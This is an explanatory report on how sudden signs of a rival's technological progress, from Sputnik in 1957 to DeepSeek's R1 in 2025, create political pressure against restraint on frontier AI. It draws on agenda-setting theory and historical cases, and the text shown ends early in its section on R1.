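# Sputnik moments and domestic pressure to abandon AI restraint

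## What is a Sputnik moment, and how does it create pressure?

A Sputnik moment is a sudden, public sign of a rival's technological progress that people at home widely take as proof that their country is falling behind. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957 to general alarm in the United States. Commentators have since applied the phrase to supercomputers, clean energy, missiles and gene editing, and in January 2025 to R1, an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such moments tend to prompt demands to speed up through more money, fewer rules and faster approvals.

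Some researchers and politicians want governments to slow or stop work on the most capable AI systems. A standard objection is that no government could keep a promise to do so once a rival visibly moved ahead. No state has yet halted this work, so the evidence on whether a halt would survive such a shock is indirect. It comes from other technologies, limits on AI that politicians have debated, and opinion polls.

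### Capability, news and conclusion

A Sputnik moment involves three separate things: what the rival can do, what the public learns about it, and what people at home conclude. In 1957 these did not match. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that the CIA had forecast as early as 1955 that a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957, and that American satellite work was roughly level with the Soviet effort. President Eisenhower knew this, but the public learned only of one launch and concluded that the whole Soviet programme had pulled ahead.

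The conclusions people draw from a new technology also depend on who made it. US researchers built a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering) that performed about as well as DeepSeek's for less than $50, and almost nobody noticed. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) infers that the nationality of DeepSeek's team drove the American reaction. The comparison is loose, since a model that cheap must build on someone else's far more expensive one, but the gap in attention was very large.

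People who agree on the facts can draw opposite lessons from them. Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) compares how officials and internet users in the United States and China interpreted DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips for training. US officials saw a leak in American export rules, while Chinese state media saw a failed blockade. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, rejects the label "Sputnik moment" itself as a relic of Cold War thinking.

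A country can also lose a lead without a shock. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI soon after R1's release, held that China had not overtaken the United States and described two ways it might. Chinese researchers could make rapid progress on a different technical path, such as brain-inspired AI, which would resemble the Sputnik launch in 1957. Or Chinese firms could put cheap models to better use across the economy, year after year, until a productivity gap opened. This second way of falling behind would be more ordinary, and no single event would reveal it.

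### Frontier AI and the kinds of restraint

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers have improved them largely by scaling. RUSI explains that performance rises with model size, the amount of data, and the computing power, or compute, used in training. Compute depends on advanced chips, which governments can withhold. The United States does this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to named countries, above all China. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of those limits. The US government extended the limits to cover the H800 in October 2023.

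R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. This makes it a different sort of evidence from a satellite, because foreign engineers can test the developer's claims almost at once and foreign companies can build on the model themselves.

Restraint is any decision not to develop a technology, or to develop it more slowly than one could. A halt is a commitment to stop developing AI beyond a stated level of capability. Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. Under ordinary regulation, a company may build as capable a model as it likes, as fast as it can, provided it meets conditions such as testing before release or reporting accidents. A rival's progress strains these policies very unequally. A country with ordinary regulation can answer a new foreign model with a better one, and a country that is pacing can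 speed up while staying below its maximum. But if a rival passes the agreed level, a country under a halt can match it only by breaking its commitment.

The effect of a shock also depends on whether the restraint is existing (a rule, treaty or promise already in force) or proposed (a limit still under debate). Opponents of a proposal need only delay it, while its supporters must hold a majority together through committee, vote and signature. Once a limit is law, the people who want to speed up must find the votes to repeal it. But if a rival pulls ahead while a country holds back, critics can blame a specific rule, which they cannot do with a bill that never passed. So a case in which a shock killed a bill is weak evidence about what the same shock would do to a law.

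### How news turns into pressure

A Sputnik moment begins with surprise, which depends on what people expected. Lehman (2016), in *“Sputnik-like” Events*, a study of technological surprise for a US weapons laboratory, notes that experts anticipated the Soviet satellite and that it had no immediate military use. The launch was humiliating because Washington had publicly announced an American satellite and let the public assume it would be first. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria made a similar point about R1. Americans had taken for granted that their money, chips and inventiveness would keep them well ahead, an assumption he called hubris. This is awkward for advocates of restraint, because a government that defends going slowly by citing a comfortable lead makes its public more likely to be shocked by a rival's advance.

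Laypeople must then be able to perceive the event themselves. In a recollection published by the National Park Service, a student at Wesleyan University looked up in October 1957, saw nothing, then went indoors and heard the satellite's beeps on NBC radio. AI usually lacks anything so concrete. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as an exception because the public could try the product, whereas most debate about AI had been abstract. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that machine-learning specialists took notice of DeepSeek's R1 when it was released on 20 January 2025, but that public attention peaked on 27 January. The technical facts had not changed in that week, but DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store and technology shares had fallen steeply.

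Press coverage amplifies the effect. In October 1957, The New York Times alone mentioned Sputnik in an average of eleven articles a day, by CSIS's count. According to the essay, an official briefing on the real state of the two programmes probably could not have competed with that coverage. Social media have since shortened the news cycle.

Next, policy entrepreneurs, who are people or groups with a ready-made proposal, use the event to get it adopted. They rarely have time to invent a proposal in response to the news, so they attach the news to something they already wanted. Many have a direct interest, though a company that gains from a proposal may also sincerely believe the argument for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from that year's US debate, when the White House was asking for advice on an AI Action Plan. Google told the government that the country was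 in a "global AI competition" and that policy decisions would determine the outcome. At a congressional hearing called *Winning the AI Race*, the argument was that America would beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations".

Opposition parties also gain from alarm, because they can blame whoever holds office. The standard example is the "missile gap" of 1960, when Democratic candidates campaigned on a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. CSIS points out that the United States was ahead at the time.

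The last step is the leader's fear of blame. Voters can easily see when a rival country takes the lead, because the event has a date and often a product they can use, whereas any harm from haste would come later and its cause would be disputed. A leader who expects more blame for falling behind than for moving too fast has reason to overreact. This step rests on inference more than the others do, because leaders seldom record such calculations. A large and visible AI accident could reverse the incentive.

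### Kingdon's windows and Birkland's events

This chain draws on two theories from political science. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda, John Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently: problems people want solved, worked-out proposals, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally the three meet and briefly open a "policy window", when a policy entrepreneur can join a proposal to a problem. On this account, a foreign satellite or AI model release adds to the problem stream but supplies no policy, so what governments adopt afterwards depends heavily on which proposals were already drafted.

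Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews four criticisms of Kingdon's scheme: it does not explain why most policies stay put for years, it covers little of what happens after an issue reaches the agenda, it gives too little weight to media and social movements, and its concepts are so loose that researchers struggle to test them. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams*, add that most studies using the framework engage only superficially with wider theory, and they attribute the framework's popularity largely to its intuitive appeal and ease of use.

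The criticism most relevant to restraint concerns what happens after an issue reaches the agenda. Later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, from which a proposal emerges, and a decision window, in which the proposal must get past vetoes and win enough votes from the parties. A shock can quickly open the agenda window, but repealing a law or leaving a treaty requires the decision window.

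Thomas Birkland defined the kind of event that can open a policy window, which he called a potential focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition in full. The event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

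Sputnik fits the definition of a focusing event fairly well, although people could only infer that it might lead to harm. An AI release fits less well, because Chinese laboratories publish new models often enough that each release is less rare, and specialists knew about R1 a week before everyone else. Applying the theory to either case is also a stretch. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) draws its evidence from natural disasters and industrial accidents, where the damage is plain to see. When the event is someone else's success, people have to interpret the damage, which leaves more room for both alarm and dismissal.

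Birkland found that groups mobilise after such events to expand the issue or to contain it, and he never claimed that the events themselves settle policy. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings as their example of attention without action, in which each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem and little changes. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that single events seldom create opportunities for policy change and that accumulated experience does more. If so, a halt might withstand one impressive foreign model but give way after several.

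*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper by the theory's own author, calls the theory "entirely retrodictive" because nobody can know how much an event will focus attention until its effects have played out. Birkland also withdrew his suggestion that events make problems clearer. He argued that large events become symbols, to which participants attach whatever meaning suits their goals. An event can still break a deadlock or speed up a trend already under way. The theory is therefore poor at forecasting, but it remains useful as a list of things to check after the fact: who had a proposal ready, which trends were already under way, and who tried to contain the issue and failed.

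Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media leads attention in Congress, but only when the discussion is about economics. Discussion of AI's ethical implications had no such effect. This suggests that public pressure may favour speed over caution, because falling behind is easy to present as an economic problem, while the case for restraint usually is not.

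### Four things a government can do

A government under pressure to act can still choose among several responses. It can choose acceleration, meaning policy that speeds its own development, or denial, meaning policy that slows the rival, such as export controls. It can reform its institutions by founding agencies, reorganising research or improving intelligence about the rival. It can also seek cooperation with the rival, on the view that the shock has made a common danger clear to both sides.

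All four followed Sputnik. Lehman lists faster missile programmes, growing official interest in export controls, and new science and defence agencies. He also says fear of Soviet missiles added to the pressure for the 1958 nuclear test moratorium. Alarm about weapons in orbit was raised at the United Nations and led to the Outer Space Treaty. The same shock contributed to both an arms build-up and two arms limits, which is reason enough not to treat "Sputnik moment" as a synonym for racing.

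The four responses would have very different effects on a country's existing halt. Accelerating frontier work ends the halt. Denying technology to the rival is compatible with the halt and may even prolong it, since a slower rival is less of a threat, though the rival may see the controls as hostile and work harder on its own chips. Institutional reform could undermine or support the halt, because a new agency might run a crash programme or might verify what the rival is doing. Cooperation is the only response that could extend the halt to both countries.

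Acceleration is still the easier response. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after a disaster do little more than send additional money to existing institutions, whereas cooperation takes time and needs the rival's consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more hopefully that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising, and that this creates more room for cooperation between rivals. Its evidence includes expert warnings in 2023 and the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. This shows that governments came to take the danger more seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they would hold back, because founding a research institute does not slow a country down in a race.

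### A common label with a thin record

American officials have declared Sputnik moments far more often than the country has acted on one. In late 2010, Energy Secretary Steven Chu warned that China was moving to take the lead in wind power, nuclear reactors and high-speed rail. Senator John Kerry and President Obama also used the phrase about clean energy and technology, according to Live Science's *What Exactly Is a ‘Sputnik Moment’?* In his January 2011 State of the Union address, Obama called the time "our generation's Sputnik moment", as MPR News' *Does America have what it takes for a Sputnik moment?* (2011) reported. Six months later he signed the Budget Control Act, which capped the federal spending that a Sputnik-style effort would have drawn on.

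Larger shocks have also failed to produce a response like the one to Sputnik. Scholars Strategy Network (2013), an association of academics who write for policymakers, argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 set off no comparable national effort, and blamed divided leaders and a smaller federal budget. *'America's Sputnik Moments'* (Hatcher, 2013) summarised an article by the political scientist Sean Kay, who saw "strategic paralysis" as the result of the 2001 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the Arab Spring. Both were measuring later events against a broad renewal of education and research, which is a high standard; the 2001 attacks did transform aviation security and much else. But the failures matter when estimating how dangerous a shock is to AI restraint. Sputnik is famous because so much followed it, so anyone who reasons from it alone will overestimate the odds of a similar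 response.

### Three later shocks

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest early parallel in AI. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. A book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck persuaded many in Congress that Japan would take over AI as it had consumer electronics. The United States then funded the Strategic Computing Initiative, through which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993.

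*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history based partly on interviews and DARPA's own files, shows how loosely the two were connected. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had visited Japan with colleagues and returned convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Congress disagreed, and in April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that his agency looked indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Cooper responded by presenting Japan as the enemy, and later admitted using the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. DARPA's formal plan, also titled *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million and justified it by battlefield needs such as autonomous vehicles and an electronic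 assistant for pilots. The plan's summary and introduction do not mention Japan.

The Japanese project made money easier to get but had much less influence on how it was spent. The same alarm also helped loosen an existing rule. In 1984, Congress cut the antitrust liability of joint research ventures to a third of its normal level. Neither programme produced the thinking machines that people had been excited about.

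In the next case, China was the country that felt behind. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game of Chinese origin, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie. Two months later the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo the country's Sputnik moment in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. AlphaGo probably made the plan more ambitious and sped it up, but the State Council had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, before either match. The White House's AI reports of October 2016 may also have spurred Chinese planners on. Public pressure can only have played a modest part, because the authorities blocked live coverage of the Ke Jie match inside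 China.

China's hypersonic test in 2021 gave the public almost nothing to see or hear. In October the Financial Times reported that China had sent a missile around the globe that summer and released from it a glide vehicle, a weapon that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, said the test was very close to a Sputnik moment. In December, *Can America meet its next Sputnik moment?* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that officials and lawmakers had been calling for a Sputnik moment for some years. People with a professional interest in such weapons had also made the comparison. Hudson Institute's *The Sputnik Moment*, which draws lessons from 1957 for a "hypersonic age", grew out of analysis for the US Navy office in charge of submarine-launched missiles.

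After China's test, the Pentagon's budget request for hypersonic research rose from $3.8 billion to $4.7 billion. The previous request, submitted months before the test, had already risen by about $600 million. The news from China therefore added at most a few hundred million dollars to an increase already under way. The United States had made no promise to hold back on hypersonic weapons, so it had no commitment to abandon.

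## What did Sputnik change in American policy?

Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had created a military research agency, a civilian space agency and a federal programme of aid to education, and President Eisenhower had a science adviser in the White House. The defence budget had also grown by about $2 billion. Eisenhower welcomed some of these changes and accepted others against his judgement, but he turned down many larger proposals.

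### What officials knew before the launch

In the summer of 1955 the American and Soviet governments both announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a cooperative research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces how the CIA's forecasts became more specific from then on. According to a March 1957 intelligence estimate, the Soviets could launch a satellite that year. In July the agency reported that a Soviet scientist had told another scientist to expect a launch in September or October. These forecasts were mostly about what the Soviets could do, and the CIA conceded in a 1958 internal review that it had never predicted that they would actually launch.

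Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's journal, and the agency had a stake in whether Washington had expected a satellite. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton, quoted in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), suspected that documents of this kind are sometimes meant to protect the agency. But the Soviet announcements were public, so the basic claim that Washington expected a satellite does not depend on the CIA's word.

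Some officials had also warned that coming second would hurt. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to Eisenhower, wrote in May 1955 that national prestige made the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which needed a new rocket and would not be ready before 1958. The Army had proposed a launcher based on the existing Redstone missile that could have been ready a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite from slowing work on military missiles, to stress its scientific purpose, and to establish that a satellite could lawfully pass over another country. In September 1956 an Army test rocket carrying sand in its nose cone climbed 682 miles, high enough to have released a satellite. Four days after Sputnik's launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Redstone could have put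 a satellite in orbit at least a year earlier.

Eisenhower thought the alarm about missiles was unjustified because of photographs taken by the U-2, a spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956. They suggested that the Soviets were still testing intercontinental missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. American bombers could also destroy the Soviet Union in response to any attack. Eisenhower saw an advantage in Sputnik, too, because no country had protested when it passed overhead. Quarles remarked that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing freedom of space before America launched its own spy satellites.

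Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, advised Eisenhower to tell the public about the flights. Eisenhower refused because they violated Soviet airspace and disclosure would put them at risk. So he had to ask the public to trust him without seeing his best evidence. That evidence was less conclusive than it looks in hindsight. The planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and in August 1958 US officials still estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, though they turned out to have only a handful.

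### From Sputnik 1 to the education act

On 5 October 1957 the White House called Sputnik a matter of "great scientific interest" and declined to comment on its military significance. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who hoped to run for president, called the satellite proof of growing Soviet superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's cost-cutting. He demanded a special session of Congress, a "missile czar" to run the whole programme, and an end to the ceiling on defence spending.

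At a press conference on 9 October 1957, Eisenhower said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota" (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). He also said that the thrust of the Soviet rocket was important, that Moscow had possibly gained a psychological advantage, and that he wished American missile work were further ahead. In defending his record, he said that the satellite project had grown from $22 million to $110 million and that military research and development cost $5.2 billion a year. Wagner (2024), in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, thinks Eisenhower might have persuaded more people if he had opened with his lack of concern and stuck to it.

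He had already begun to change course in private. The day before the press conference, he asked the defence secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket for a satellite launch, according to *One Small Ball in the Air*, a chapter of a NASA history. The order took a month to reach the Army's rocket team in Alabama.

By then the Soviets had launched Sputnik 2, on 3 November. It weighed 1,121 pounds, about six times as much as the first satellite, and carried a dog. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) says the second launch came so soon partly because the American outcry over the first had shown Soviet leaders how much a satellite could achieve.

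In a televised address on 7 November, Eisenhower announced that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser, and that one official in the Defense Department would direct all missile development. On 25 November Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the satellite and missile programmes. A former aide said that Johnson had started planning them on the night of the first launch. Eisenhower had a mild stroke on the day the hearings opened and never gave the third of his planned speeches on the subject.

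On 6 December 1957 the Navy tried to launch a small satellite in front of the press. The Vanguard rocket rose four feet, fell back and exploded, and headline writers called it "Flopnik". The Army succeeded on the night of 31 January 1958 with Explorer 1. By the end of March the United States had three satellites in orbit, though the Soviet Union had launched the first.

In February 1958 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy put military space work under a new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the forerunner of DARPA, to stop the armed services from competing over it. Several senators wanted to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission or to a new department of science. Eisenhower at first preferred to leave all space work to the military, but Killian and his colleagues argued for a civilian agency built from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which dated from 1915. Eisenhower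 sent Congress the plan for NASA on 2 April and signed the act on 29 July, after reluctantly accepting the Space Council that Johnson wanted.

The National Defense Education Act, signed on 2 September, fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower and Marion Folsom, his secretary for health, education and welfare, had given up on a bill to build classrooms because disputes over desegregation kept blocking it. They had decided to promote mathematics and science teaching instead, and Sputnik made that plan urgent. The administration's four-year programme would cost $1.6 billion. The House replaced the programme's 10,000 scholarships a year with a loan fund, which Eisenhower preferred. Congress also raised the National Science Foundation's appropriation for 1959 to $134 million, almost $100 million more than the year before.

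### The Gaither report

The most extreme demands came from a panel that Eisenhower himself had appointed. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, his National Security Council ordered studies of a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. More than ninety people took part in the main study, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report. H. Rowan Gaither, who chaired the Ford Foundation, led the panel, which soon went beyond shelters. Robert Sprague, one of its leaders, explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986) that protecting the bombers would protect the population best, because an attack was unlikely if the bomber force was safe from surprise.

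The panel presented its report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), on the day of Eisenhower's television address. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of the American bomber force on the ground. The panel recommended a first deployment of 600 intercontinental missiles instead of the planned 80, and 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of the planned 60. These and other urgent measures would cost an extra $3–5 billion a year for five years, not counting shelters.

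Eisenhower accepted some of the panel's advice but thought that spending on this scale would damage the economy and lead towards a "garrison state", in which the government controlled so much of life that there would be little left to defend. He told his advisers that if they were in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the whole list, whatever it did to the people. The historian David Snead, whom Wagner quotes, faulted the panel for never asking how likely the Soviets were to risk attacking. The panel also worked without the U-2 photographs, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017).

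The secret report leaked within a month, and in December The Washington Post published a summary by Chalmers Roberts, who wrote that it showed the country in the gravest danger in its history. To the public, an official document now seemed to confirm what Symington had been saying, and Eisenhower could rebut it only by revealing the spy flights.

### What he conceded, and what it cost

Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic claims about Soviet missiles raised defence spending by about $2 billion, or about 5 per cent of the $38 billion in appropriations that Eisenhower had requested in 1957. He told McElroy and Killian that he did not want to spend money merely to answer public pressure, but he did so anyway. To pay for the increase, his budget cut spending on hospitals and urban development. He refused Symington's call for a special session and never adopted a national shelter programme.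 He appointed an official inside the Defense Department instead of a missile czar.

Wagner counts the $2 billion increase as a victory for Eisenhower, because the Gaither panel had wanted much more. This is generous, since almost any increase looks modest beside the panel's figures, and Eisenhower thought the extra money unnecessary. The claim that he had neglected missiles was wrong. The United States spent $3 million on them in 1953 and $1.4 billion in 1957, so most of the build-up came before Sputnik.

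It is harder to measure how much Sputnik hurt Eisenhower politically. His Gallup approval rating fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, and critics portrayed him as a complacent golfer. But a recession had begun, and in September he had sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. The pollster Claude Robinson found that Eisenhower's popularity had dropped in the summer and fell no further because of Sputnik. It reached its lowest point in April 1958, when American satellites were already in orbit, which suggests that the economy hurt him more than Sputnik did. The Republicans lost heavily in that November's congressional elections, after the recession.

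The lasting damage came from the charge of a "missile gap". A speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing in the mid-1970s traced the idea to the Gaither report. John F. Kennedy used the phrase in August 1958 and made the charge part of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower arranged intelligence briefings for Kennedy and Johnson that July, but Kennedy kept making the charge. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that if there was a gap, it favoured the United States. Satellite photographs later that year showed about ten operational Soviet missiles, while the United States had 57.

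Eisenhower could not run again, so his vice president, Richard Nixon, had to answer to voters for the administration's record. Nixon had seen the danger early, urging Eisenhower in 1957 to say that money was no object and publicly warning against dismissing Sputnik as a stunt. He lost to Kennedy by about 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote. The missile gap may have decided so close an election, but so may many other factors. The gap did not exist, but belief in it still affected policy after the campaign, helping to justify the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that the next two administrations deployed.

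### Did the public panic first?

The traditional account is that ordinary Americans were frightened and politicians responded. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion, and Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, as summarised by Wagner, argues instead that most people stayed calm and that the crisis came from "elite voices", chiefly politicians and journalists. Some believed the country was in danger, while others saw a chance to hurt Eisenhower. Scientists and defence companies joined in because they could expect more government money.

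Much of the polling evidence comes from a seminar held in Washington a year after the launch and recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). At the seminar, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the surveys and paraphrased their questions. The last two rows below show two Gallup findings, reported by American Heritage, that look more alarming.

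| Survey | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion Research Corporation | How does America stand against Russia? | 13% dangerously behind; 36% behind but will catch up; 46% at least level |
| Gallup, Washington and Chicago | Is the satellite a blow to American prestige? | 50% yes |
| Gallup | Who will make the next great scientific advance? | 60% America |
| Minneapolis Star and Tribune, Minnesota | Could America launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet success? | 65% yes |
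| Sidney Hollander Associates, Baltimore | How did the Russians manage it? | 54% did not know; 25% said they try harder |
| Gallup, soon after the launch | Who leads "in the development of missiles and long-distance rockets"? | About half said the Soviets |
| Gallup, early 1958 | Could Soviet missiles wipe out most American cities in a few hours? | More than a third said yes |

These results conflict less than the historians' interpretations do. In the Opinion Research Corporation's survey, 49 per cent thought the country was behind, close to the half who told Gallup that the Soviets led in missiles. But most of that 49 per cent also expected America to catch up, so a historian can cite the same people as evidence of worry or of confidence.

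Robinson's survey suggests that Americans were confident. About 95 per cent of people knew about Sputnik, but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80 per cent believed the country was at least even or would soon catch up. Asked why America had fallen behind in missiles, 69 per cent blamed science education and 39 per cent blamed Eisenhower's leadership. Robinson ran the Opinion Research Corporation, so his figures and those in the table may come from the same survey and should not count as two independent findings.

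American Heritage also cites a poll in which one American in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s. Sputnik probably did not cause this expectation. *The Missile Gap*, a sociology dissertation (Gresham, 2015), reproduces a 1957 Gallup survey in which 32 per cent said there would be "another world war within the next five years". Gresham treats the survey as a reaction to Sputnik, but Gallup probably conducted it before the launch, in which case the fear of war predated Sputnik and hardly changed.

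Gresham makes the best case that public concern came first. He argues that grassroots worry about Soviet rockets was genuine and reasonable, and that interested groups then used it for their own ends. The journalist and pollster Samuel Lubell also found misgivings in New Jersey beneath an outward lack of concern. But some of Gresham's evidence suggests the opposite. In December 1957 the Chicago Tribune attacked a group of prominent citizens who were forming a committee to alert the country and win support for more spending. Gresham himself says these people were not content to leave the public to react to Sputnik on its own. They would have had little reason to organise if the public had already been demanding action.

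The timing also supports Mieczkowski. Symington and Johnson were at work within hours, before anyone had polled the public, whereas the wider furore took several days to build. Press coverage also varied. The New York Times gave the launch a three-row headline, but the Milwaukee Sentinel ran a short item on its third page. An editorial of 8 October, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Space* (2007), mocked American spokesmen for behaving like juveniles. Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where leaders took newspaper coverage as a measure of public feeling.

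Politicians and the press therefore probably led the alarm, and part of the public grew more worried over the winter, after a second Sputnik, a televised launch failure and a leaked report. A US Information Agency analysis from October 1957, which NASA has published, found that near-hysteria in America was making friendly countries more anxious. Most voters were calm, but this mattered little for policy because officials believed voters were alarmed.

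### The science advisers and the test ban

The Sputnik crisis also changed who advised the president. Since 1951, a Science Advisory Committee had operated within the Office of Defense Mobilization, a planning agency. At a meeting in October 1957, one of its members, the physicist Isidor Rabi, suggested that Eisenhower appoint a personal science adviser. Eisenhower chose Killian and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Killian attended meetings of the cabinet and the National Security Council. A meeting record published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, shows him asking whether the Gaither panel's warning about the bombers was valid at all. He and his colleagues had enough influence to change Eisenhower's mind about a civilian space agency.

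Eisenhower's science advisers also helped move him towards a ban on nuclear tests. Until then he had heard about testing mainly from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and from weapons scientists such as Edward Teller, who opposed a ban. Teller and a colleague argued in Life magazine that the Soviets could cheat without detection. In early 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe examined how well instruments could detect secret tests. That April the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that stopping tests would be to America's advantage, and its chairman, James Killian, told Eisenhower. Eisenhower then pressed Moscow for talks between technical experts, who met in Geneva that summer and judged that a system for monitoring a ban was feasible. In August he offered to suspend American tests, and the moratorium of 1958–61 began that autumn.

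Sputnik plausibly led to the moratorium, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The crisis clearly gave the scientists better access to Eisenhower, though Killian had already led a secret study of military technology for him in 1954. The scientists also clearly gave him an expert answer to Strauss and Teller. It is much less clear that he would have kept testing without them. Gresham points out that Eisenhower had called for a two-year ban before Sputnik, although Moscow rejected the conditions in the American proposal. In the Gallup survey that Gresham reproduces, 52 per cent of respondents saw a real danger in radioactive fallout and 63 per cent wanted the United States to stop testing if every other country did. In March 1958 the Soviets announced a halt to their own tests, which also put Washington under pressure to reply.

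Sputnik probably affected the timing of the decision and the president's confidence in it. He was already inclined to stop nuclear testing, and Sputnik brought in advisers who could tell him that stopping was technically defensible. PSAC thought that the United States was ahead in warheads and that a test ban would preserve the lead for a while. The advisers won him over partly with this competitive argument, which would have been much harder to make if America had been behind.

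### What the case says about restraint

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States was already building missiles as a top priority and had publicly promised to launch a satellite. Since it had no halt on either, the case cannot show whether a country would abandon a halt because a rival had moved ahead.

The closest thing to restraint was the satellite schedule, since the government had knowingly chosen a slower rocket over a faster one. That choice held only briefly after Sputnik. On 8 October 1957 Eisenhower asked for the Army's rocket, though two days later he told the National Security Council that he could imagine nothing more important than standing firmly behind the existing programme. One purpose of the slower schedule was to establish freedom of space, and because Sputnik had just done that, the government had little reason to defend the delay. Nobody had chosen the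 slower schedule out of concern that a faster satellite would be dangerous.

Eisenhower's limit on defence spending is a better comparison, because he believed that breaking it would do lasting harm. Under pressure he loosened the limit but did not abandon it. He had advantages that few leaders would have. He was a five-star general whom the public trusted on military questions, he had seen the photographs, and he could not run for re-election. Even so, the restraint depended on his staying in office. Nixon, who did have to face the voters, wanted to spend more, and Kennedy, who beat him, had campaigned on the claim that Eisenhower had spent too little.

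## What did DeepSeek's R1 change?

The release of DeepSeek's R1 wiped about $589 billion off Nvidia's market value in a single day. People in Washington cited it to support almost every AI policy proposed at the time, but it is much harder to find an American policy that exists because of it. The biggest policy changes of that winter, including the repeal of President Biden's AI order, came before most politicians were talking about R1. The United States also had no halt on frontier AI in force, so the episode is evidence only about how this kind of pressure affects ordinary regulation and proposed restraint.

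### From V3 to the market fall

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. In late December 2024 it published V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, and reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier research. For comparison, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. V3 interested specialists but caused no public alarm.

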